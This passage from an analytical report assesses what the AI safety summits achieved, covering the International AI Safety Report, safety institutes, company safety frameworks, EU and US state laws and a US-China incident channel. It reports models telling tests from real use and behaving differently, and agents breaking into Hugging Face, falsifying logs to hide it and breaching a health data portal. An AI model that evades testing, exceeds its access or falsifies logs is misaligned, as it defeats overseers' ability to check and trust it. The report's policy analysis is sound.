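Derik Broekhoff, the Production Gap report's coordinating lead author, said in its press release that the court had emphasised an obligation to move away from fossil fuels. That goes somewhat further than the judges, who did not order anyone to phase out production. The opinion is also advisory, so its value will depend on whether national courts and other governments use it.

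Climate lawsuits have worked best where the required emissions cut was clear and the judges were independent. In November 2024 a Dutch appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but overturned an order to cut them by 45 percent, because it found no consensus on a percentage for an individual company. American federal courts dismissed *Juliana*, the best-known climate case against the US government. Courts in Saudi Arabia or Russia are unlikely to restrain their governments' oil companies. Lawsuits therefore put the most pressure on governments that were already fairly cautious, which would be a serious weakness in an AI race led by the United States and China.

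Qualifiers such as "nationally determined" let a government tell the public it has agreed while giving a judge less to enforce.

### What carries over to AI

The International Court's reasoning does not apply to the AI summits, because there is no treaty that their declarations could help to interpret. A claim like Urgenda's is slightly more feasible, since the European Convention on Human Rights already binds Britain and nearly all of Europe. A claimant could cite the Bletchley warning, but the summits have produced no figure comparable to the 25 percent emissions cut that the Dutch judges could use.

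Climate diplomats can also bargain over a measurable quantity, emissions. Governments report their emissions, submit new pledges every five years and review collective progress, and outsiders can check the results. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous or hasty a country's AI development is. Computing power comes closest because chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of it. Without a measure, critics can accuse a government of racing but can't publish a figure for the gap every autumn, as they can for emissions.

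The climate record is an optimistic guide to what summit promises alone can achieve, because climate pledges were backed by a treaty, inventories and regular reviews. With these, governments slowed the growth of emissions, but they still plan more than twice the fossil fuel production consistent with 1.5°C, and the United States left the treaty after a change of government. Solar panels and electric cars also let a country keep growing while it burns less coal and oil, whereas a government that wants a frontier model's capabilities has no safer product to buy instead.

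Delay may also do more harm with AI than with climate change. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. That is serious, but cutting emissions late still helps. If a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, a limit agreed after its release might come too late.

The incentives to break ranks also differ. Let *b* be the economic gain a country expects from going ahead, *s* the value of the military or strategic lead it would win or keep, and *h* the part of the resulting harm that would fall on the country itself. It goes ahead if

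*b* + *s* > *h*.

For oil, *s* is usually small, and for an importer it can be negative, because dependence on foreign fuel is a weakness. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, one of the tracker's researchers argued that the case for renewables had never been stronger. Security can thus push a country towards its climate pledges. With AI, security pushes a country away from its pledges whatever its rival does, because going ahead wins a lead over a rival that holds back and avoids falling behind one that races. An unverified promise from the rival doesn't change that incentive.

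However, *h* could be much larger for AI. An oil exporter suffers only a small share of the damage from its oil because the warming affects the whole world. A loss of control over an advanced model might hit the developer's own country first. A government that fully believed the Bletchley warning would therefore have a selfish reason for restraint that no oil exporter has. The leading governments have mostly acted as if they thought such a disaster unlikely or feared a rival's lead more.

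## What survived of the safety report and the institute network?

Climate negotiators argue over figures that a scientific panel has already assessed. The AI summits' nearest equivalents to that panel are the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on advanced AI, and the network of safety institutes. Both survived into 2026 and are the best evidence for the channel account. But neither now has the official support of both leading AI powers. China backs only the report, while the United States no longer backs it and belongs only to the network.

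### How scientists write the report

The safety report came more from the meeting at Bletchley Park than from the declaration, in which governments promised only to support a network of research. On the second day, the countries attending agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain's technology department had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

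According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 writes the text and has full discretion over it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A later draft goes to companies, campaign groups, senior researchers and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives technical feedback but does not approve the report. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio's team can therefore publish faster and more bluntly, but no government has agreed to what it publishes. The writers also make no policy recommendations.

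The series depends heavily on Britain. The British government commissioned the report and owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. A British government that lost interest could probably end the series.

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The writers then decided that a yearly report was too slow for the subject, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, and published a short update in October 2025. A second update came in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, it found that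 the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

The second full edition of the safety report, published on 3 February 2026, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous capability. This is a problem for the safety institutes, whose main job is testing.

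The team does not appear to have issued another update or announced a third edition since then. By the same point in 2025 it had published two updates. The gap may mean the project is in trouble, or that the writers are preparing an edition for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

### The American decision not to back the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition of the safety report named the US Commerce Department among its backers. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version. Thirty countries nominated experts to the first panel and 29 to the second, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN.

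The US government has not explained the decision. The administration may have disliked the report's content, and it was also leaving other international bodies at the time. The report lost little expertise, since many American academics still worked on it and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it.

In February 2026 the United States declined to back a report on the dangers of AI. Less than three weeks later, it endorsed a summit declaration that left those dangers out, as the symptom account would predict. This timing is more informative than the practical loss of US support.

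India's conduct as host that month is also hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence from the summits shapes what governments sign. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition in which he called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi declaration then left out safety and risk.

### The British and American institutes

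At Bletchley, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to develop the means to do it, "depending on their circumstances". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this testing. The institutes' later history is hard to follow because they have been renamed often.

| Body | Founding name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
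| United States | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

Britain renamed its institute days after the Paris summit and narrowed its work somewhat. When the government hosted the Bletchley summit, it wanted the institute to explore everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In 2025 ministers dropped bias and put more weight on crime and national security, but the institute kept testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had tested more than 30 of these models by the end of the year.

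The American change went further. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in "under the guise of national security", and told the centre to enhance American innovation. The centre was also to assess how foreign systems affected American interests. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. The security flaws may well have been real, but a body that began as a summit's response to shared danger had supplied material for national competition more directly than the declarations ever did.

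Names are a poor test of survival, so it is better to look at money, access to models, published work and influence.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A reference entry, *US AI Safety Institute*, also gives $10 million for March 2024. The American centre's funding has therefore not grown, while the models have become far more capable and the companies far richer.

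Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model, but the American centre has gained access. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, and it had already renegotiated earlier partnerships to suit the new administration, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

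The American record is worse on published work. The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. However, NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, lists a set of practices from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The practices are advice for companies and do not tell the public what a particular model can do.

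The clearest examples of the institutes' influence are small repairs. In 2025 OpenAI said that testers at the American centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day, and that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. These fixes probably made the product safer, and they did not delay it much.

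Larger decisions have bypassed the American centre. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for some weeks. The following month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after a limited preview, which the government had requested so it could assess the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. These were unusually strong interventions for a government that rejects regulation. Yet the centre was not a main party to the Anthropic dispute, and the White House did not name it among the agencies in a new security programme that July, as Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian technology site in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. The national cyber director, a White House official, carried out a June order meant to let the government see more models before release, according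 to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The administration removed one director within days in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving no permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had since asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics quoted there fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a well-funded testing team that reported only in secret would be useful mainly to Washington.

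### What the network has tested

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), the members said they were building on the statement about safety science that leaders had annexed to the Seoul Declaration six months earlier. This is the shortest path from a summit text to a working body in the series, and it is the kind of path the channel account predicts.

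The members have run at least three joint exercises.

- In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open models. They learned that small differences in method could change the results.
- The second covered safeguards in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages. The safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.
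- A third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The testers looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, but they were mainly interested in how to run such tests at all.

A ministry in Nairobi or Canberra can use the second result when deciding whether to trust a chatbot in a local language. None of the exercises was designed to decide whether a company should release a frontier model. The United States is not listed as a participant in the last two exercises.

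American officials chaired the network at its launch. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members adopted its present name and made Britain the "Network Coordinator", a role with no obvious power over the others. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirms both changes and lists the same ten members. In it, ministers and officials talk mostly about trust, which they say people need before they will adopt AI. The word "safety" no longer appears in the names of the network or its British and American members. It may have been dropped to keep the Americans in, although no government has said so.

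The United States stayed in the network. Before the New Delhi summit, the members agreed a list of good practices for automated testing, which NIST also published, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In July they expanded the list into a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). So the network is producing more than it did in its first year, on a subject its members hardly disagree about.

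Sharing information about dangerous incidents is more contentious, and in autumn 2026 France tried to organise it outside the network. It asked the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and exchange reports of risks and incidents. The United States would not join a statement with the other six and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). Four of those six countries and the EU already belong to the network, as does the United States. The French government evidently did not think the network could do this job, and the American reply suggests that US reluctance was the reason.

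### Where China stands

China nominated an expert to the safety report's panel in 2026, and two of the report's senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China Daily, a state newspaper, pointed out that the report highlighted a Chinese government framework for AI safety. Beijing evidently sees some advantage in taking part, and doing so commits it to little because the report's findings are not binding.

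China has never belonged to the institute network, which grew out of a Seoul summit text that China had not signed. Chinese research bodies formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. China's absence matters more in the network than it would in the report. Anyone can read and summarise Chinese research, but two rivals can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability only if their testers work on it together. The members also have good reasons for caution. A detailed test of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon is itself sensitive, and American officials would be very unlikely to share one with Beijing under present conditions.

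### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with findings in seven areas, including security, agriculture and culture, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A few days later all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

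The summits deserve only a little credit for this. The idea came from the UN's advisory body and from an agreement on digital policy that governments adopted in 2024, though the Paris signatories reaffirmed their support for it.

So far the UN bodies add to the summits' work. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, is best placed to prevent duplication. He and his colleagues limited the 2026 safety report to dangers at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's broader assessment. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered. The panel does not test models, so it cannot replace the institutes.

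The UN's scientific report could still replace the safety report. Finance ministries may ask why they should pay for two reports with the same chairman, and the UN's has the wider membership. The change would be a loss for anyone mainly worried about catastrophe, because a few chapters in a broad survey would replace a report devoted to that subject. However, the UN dialogue has a standing mandate from every government, which the summits lack, so it could still meet if no country offered to host another summit.

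The US government is openly hostile to forums such as the Global Dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained in New Delhi that they "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on the same day 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their request suggests that they don't think any existing body already does this.

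### A channel kept open, or a technical service?

The best precedent for the channel reading comes from nuclear testing. In 1976 governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to work out how to detect underground explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union tested hundreds more bombs while the scientists agreed on instruments and formats and ran international trials of their methods. When political conditions changed in the 1990s, negotiators could use the group's work to build the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban, whose stations nobody could have designed in a few months. The treaty has still not entered into force, but the stations work.

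AI testers could play a similar part. A limit on dangerous capabilities would need an agreed way to measure them, and the institutes are training people to do this and comparing methods. On this reading, the network would be useful in a future negotiation, so it hardly matters that it has not slowed anyone down yet. Disbanding it would set this work back by years.

But the seismologists came from both of the rival powers, and the network's testers do not. The seismologists also measured something that stayed the same, since an explosion of a given size shook the ground as much in 1996 as in 1976. AI testers have to start again with each generation of models, some of which now behave differently when they detect a test. In late 2026 the British institute warned policymakers that model monitoring was advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to *AI safety*, a news digest from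 AIAIAI.FYI. A channel that takes 20 years to become useful may be too slow for AI.

The opposing reading is that governments have gained a technical service. The institutes find faults, companies repair them, and better products reach the market with fewer embarrassing failures. A state that wants to win a race in AI has good reason to fund this work, just as an army pays people to test its weapons. This explains why the Trump administration kept the American centre and signed new testing agreements while it withdrew from shared assessments of risk. It also explains why the network has made most progress on methods that don't limit how fast any member develops AI.

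The work has narrowed considerably since Bletchley. According to the summit record, participants discussed testing, but also giving voluntary promises a legal basis and requiring developers to prove a model was safe before releasing it, perhaps once it passed a certain threshold. They agreed to return to such ideas in Korea and France, but no institute has the authority to hold back a model until its developer proves it is safe.

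For now, the technical service reading fits the institutes better, since it explains what they do and which governments fund them. The channel reading fits the safety report better. Its writers have no product to improve, they publish alarming findings about companies from every country, and officials from China, the EU and India have nominated experts to check those findings. The report does little to shield racing governments from criticism, and critics can quote it against them, but it has not yet made any of those governments slow down.

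## Did any firmer rule or agreement grow out of the summits?

The safety institutes can test a model but cannot stop a company from releasing it. By late 2026, however, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws covering the most capable models, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The summits had some influence on the laws, mostly through promises that companies made at Seoul in 2024, but very little on the agreement between the United States and China.

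A rule can resemble a summit text without being based on it, because people who worry about the same dangers often think of the same remedies. A citation, borrowed wording or a deadline that companies met is better evidence of a summit's influence.

Some people expected the summits to produce rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described an emerging regime in which developers would report their largest training runs and submit models to independent tests, "coordinated by AI Summits every six to twelve months". He wanted national rules to lead to an international agency, with governments developing its safeguards at the summits. He also proposed barring countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. He acknowledged that all this might take decades. Within five months, the United States had revoked the executive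 order he treated as one of the regime's foundations and had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration.

### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Four more joined later, among them the chipmaker Nvidia. Chinese companies went further at Seoul than their government, which endorsed neither of the texts that governments issued there.

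Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it would stay below them. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

No government at any of the summits promised anything as definite as the companies did. But each company chose its own thresholds, and could choose ones it never expected to reach. It could also withhold commercially sensitive details, and nobody was responsible for checking.

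Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit. The summit set a deadline and brought in more companies.

### Who kept the promise

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. Zhipu was among those that had not. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025.

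Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI issued a draft at about the same time. The Paris summit opened on 10 February. Most of these companies would probably have written a framework eventually, because they were also preparing for European rules that would soon call for something similar. But those rules took effect in August, so the deadline set at Seoul is the obvious reason for the rush in February. Seoul very probably made several large companies publish sooner, and this is the best-supported effect of any summit text.

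Companies' use of the frameworks has been less impressive. xAI said it would finish its draft within three months and took about six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google answered that it was honouring its commitments. The letter is the closest anyone has come to using a summit promise as the Moscow dissidents used the Helsinki Accords, because it tied a specific act to the clause it allegedly broke. But it embarrassed a company rather than a government, and the model had already been on the market for five months.

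### Promises that companies took back

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that others had imitated. In earlier versions, the company had committed to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

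A serious argument supports both changes. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the pause may leave everyone worse off. But the argument is strongest when several companies are close in capability, which is also when a promise not to proceed would matter most. Governments use the same reasoning to explain why they cannot slow down alone.

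The voluntary promise lasted less than two years at Anthropic, the company that had done most to invent it. Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments is debatable, since they let each company define intolerable risk for itself. Either way, the governments that had announced the commitments could do nothing about it.

### The European rules

EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed their commitments at Seoul. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Negotiators had agreed on these duties the previous December, so the duties cannot have come from the Seoul commitments.

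They could owe something to Bletchley, since the act repeats some of the declaration's wording. Recital 110 says that "international approaches" have drawn attention to risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. A recital explains a law and creates no duty, but courts and regulators consult recitals when they interpret the articles. A phrase from a non-binding declaration thus became part of the official explanation of a binding law, as the channel account predicts.

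In mid-November 2023, about two weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that the EU's AI Act leave foundation models to codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The declaration did not stop the three governments from putting national champions first. The binding duties on these models stayed in the act because the European Parliament resisted the proposal and had the power to refuse it.

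The Code of Practice of July 2025 tells companies how to meet the act's duties. Its safety chapter asks a developer to write a framework, say in advance which risks it would not accept, and give the framework to the EU's AI Office. It singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

This is very close to what companies had promised at Seoul, and the act required the drafters to take "international approaches" into account. But the drafters could have found the same ideas in the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023, which were also the models for the Seoul commitments. The summit's main contribution was probably to weaken the companies' objections, because a company that had publicly promised to write a safety framework could hardly argue to the EU that writing one was unreasonable.

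Even so, Meta, a Seoul signatory, refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the act, under which the Commission can fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

### California, New York and Illinois

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before the Seoul summit. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write and follow a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener used their report in drafting a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

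SB 53 requires large developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. The legislature noted in the bill's findings that major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. It did not credit the Seoul summit for that practice, but the finding was easier to make in 2025, when a dozen companies published frameworks, than it would have been in early 2024, when only two did.

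SB 53's definition of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, comes more clearly from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used almost the same words. Belfield had already noted in 2024 that this figure was becoming the standard for extra scrutiny. Trump revoked the order, but the threshold remains in state law. If the approaching Bletchley summit led Biden to issue the order sooner, the summit also contributed to the threshold in a small and indirect way.

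New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the final version as building on California's law, so any influence from the Seoul commitments came through that law. The version legislators passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest any of these states came to enacting the last clause of the Seoul commitments, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it. Illinois legislators took up frontier models later, in SB 315, when they could draw on both the California and New York laws.

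These laws would not have prevented Anthropic's change of policy. Under SB 53, a developer must follow its current framework but may change it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

| Step | Visible link to a summit | Would it have come anyway? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three company frameworks | None to Seoul, which they preceded | Yes | High |
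| Later company frameworks | A deadline set at Seoul | Mostly, but later | Fairly high |
| Duties in the EU AI Act | Bletchley wording in a recital | Yes | High |
| EU Code of Practice | Close resemblance to the Seoul commitments | Yes, against more resistance | Moderate |
| SB 53 | A company practice that Seoul helped to spread | Probably | Moderate |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Only through earlier laws and company practice | Probably | Low to moderate |

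On this evidence, the summits helped spread a practice that legislators later made compulsory. They deserve a little of the credit for the laws, but most belongs to the companies that wrote the first frameworks and to legislators in the EU and California, who had started work before the Seoul summit.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Washington meeting produced two agreements on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

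The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two things, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. The only obvious difference is that the White House wrote of "super intelligence", a term it said both leaders had agreed to use, while the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". Wang Yi, the foreign minister, added that the two countries would jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

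The leaders sounded further apart. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Neither statement commits anyone to much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, although analysts valued the working groups the two sides had set up.

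Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow AI development.

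### Three versions of Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting did not end in a joint text on AI, so its results depend on who described them.

The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no details, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington had not yet published its own account. Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to a report by the official Xinhua agency relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

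Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. This was a change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win the race. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

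Bessent, also speaking on 20 November, described an agreement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

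The military pledge can't have come from the AI summits, which deal with civil uses. Its nearest precedent is the agreement between Biden and Xi, in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, the United States and China agreed between themselves to something similar to the military AI principles nine months after both refused to sign those principles in Spain. They evidently preferred a promise between two leaders to a text drafted by many governments, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win their agreement at large meetings.

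### What counts as an incident?

Nobody has said publicly what would oblige one government to warn the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would require a warning, and who would be at each end of the line. A week before Shenzhen, Bessent's published remarks still gave no start date or procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

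Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what would trigger the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold is much higher. An agent can break into thousands of websites without hurting anyone, and under his threshold the other government might never hear of it.

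Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report an incident abroad until it has a domestic system that makes companies report incidents. California has such a system, but a state emergency office doesn't represent the United States.

Cold War agreements show what a finished agreement would contain. In the "hotline" memorandum of June 1963, Washington and Moscow specified the equipment, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, which gave officials on both sides a definition they could apply at any hour.

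Even a well-designed channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thought that an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protected the sensitive information shared through it. The balloon episode suggests that the two governments may also stop talking for political reasons, just when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

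### Why the two governments talked

Earlier bilateral talks explain a good deal about the 2026 dialogue, which revives their format under a new name. Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California on 15 November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the California meeting, which may have helped a little by showing that AI was safe to discuss. But the two governments had been planning the leaders' meeting separately from the summit, and they had much else to talk about.

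The incidents of summer 2026 best explain the channel itself. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both cases as examples of the danger the channel is meant to address. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, described a problem that a line for urgent messages is well suited to address: if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that this was not an attack.

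The incidents do less to explain why the dialogue exists. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent told CNBC before the September agreement that talks on guardrails were under way. In the same interview he discussed the sudden gain in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Treasury's work with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses in their systems. He doubted that the discussions would be happening if China were ahead. He said Washington would put "U.S. best practices" and "U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the world.

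On that view, leading the race makes talks possible. Chan made a similar point when he told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve them. If both are right, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could end American interest in talks, even though the danger of accidents would then be greater.

Both leaders also had their own reasons to cooperate on AI safety. Trump came home from Asia with few concrete results. According to KJZZ, he was under pressure from technology outages, which had led him to replace his cyber director, and from voters in both parties who opposed unlimited growth of data centres. Xi wanted to stop the United States from adding to its export controls, which it had tightened again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times, called Trump "Xi's best option",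 since officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within his administration. Cooperating on AI safety let Xi keep that relationship friendly without giving up much.

None of these causes involves the AI summits, and the two governments' accounts, as reported by news agencies, don't mention them. The closest match in a summit text is the Seoul leaders' plan to monitor safety incidents, which China never endorsed. China did endorse the Bletchley text, but that text doesn't include the idea of a hotline.

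The summits therefore deserve little credit for the US–China track, because Washington and Beijing would very probably have agreed on some kind of incident channel in 2026 without them. The summits could still prove useful to it later. Triolo suggested to VOA that existing safety institutes might supply the technical staff, and the American institute dates from the Bletchley summit. It is unknown whether either government will use its institute this way.

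This agreement also may not be much firmer than a summit declaration. It involves the two countries that matter most and has a practical purpose, but so far it has no published rules and no known staff. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, though he thought dialogue could build some confidence. Bessent saw no conflict between dialogue and competition. He told CNBC after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

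### The meeting in Miami

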